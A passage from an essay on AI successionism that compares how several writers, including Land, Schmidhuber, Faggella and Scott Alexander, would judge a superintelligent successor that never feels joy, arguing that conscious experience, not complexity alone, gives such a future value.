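A successor might grow more intelligent forever and fill galaxies with structures no human could have imagined, but never enjoy any of it. These writers' statements elsewhere suggest how each would judge this outcome. The table includes Scott Alexander, who discusses possible conditions for accepting AI successors in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He would want them to be conscious, and would prefer a society of distinct individuals to a single hive mind. He also notes that any goal may lead an AI to study physics, but not every goal leads to art or music.

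| Writer | What they praise | Likely view of the joyless successor |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Intelligence and inhuman knowledge | Would welcome it |
| Lumpenspace | Intelligence, complexity, agency and understanding | Would probably welcome it |
| Schmidhuber | Growing complexity | Might doubt that it was joyless |
| Faggella | Consciousness, bliss and new kinds of value | Would reject it if it wasn't conscious |
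| Alexander | Consciousness, individuality, art and curiosity | Would be reluctant, especially if it wasn't conscious |

Schmidhuber might question the example because his theory connects learning with pleasure. He noticed himself grinning, for instance, as he learned to juggle. If the reward for compression progress is a kind of joy, a successor that keeps learning can't be joyless. That would make his successor more attractive, but the reason would be that someone in it was enjoying the discoveries.

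Complexity alone would not satisfy Faggella, but whether he would accept a joyless successor depends on what "joyless" means. A successor that felt nothing would have let the flame go out. If it were conscious but never happy, it would keep the flame burning without the bliss he hopes for, and he might still accept it if it created other kinds of value.

Even Land and lumpenspace probably don't value complexity by itself. They seem to value intelligence most, and complexity as a sign or product of it. The storms on a gas giant are intricate and always changing, but they never become more intelligent, so lumpenspace would presumably count them as residue too. A mind that understood everything should appeal to Land even if its design were very simple.

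Taylor's answers show a limit to this. When asked whether she could imagine valuing a being less as it grew endlessly smarter, she said she might not want an AI to get smarter if it tortured people. Someone who values intelligence can make that exception by letting suffering outweigh intelligence. But then feelings matter too, and it would be odd if only bad feelings mattered.

Land can avoid this by denying that feelings matter at all. But an argument from the critic of successionism, about people who find mathematics beautiful and conclude that it is valuable in itself, also applies to him. Their experience is evidence that it is good for a mind to contemplate mathematics, but not that mathematics would be good with no mind to contemplate it. Similarly, a reader may feel awe at the thought of an intelligence that grows forever, but the joyless successor would never feel that awe.
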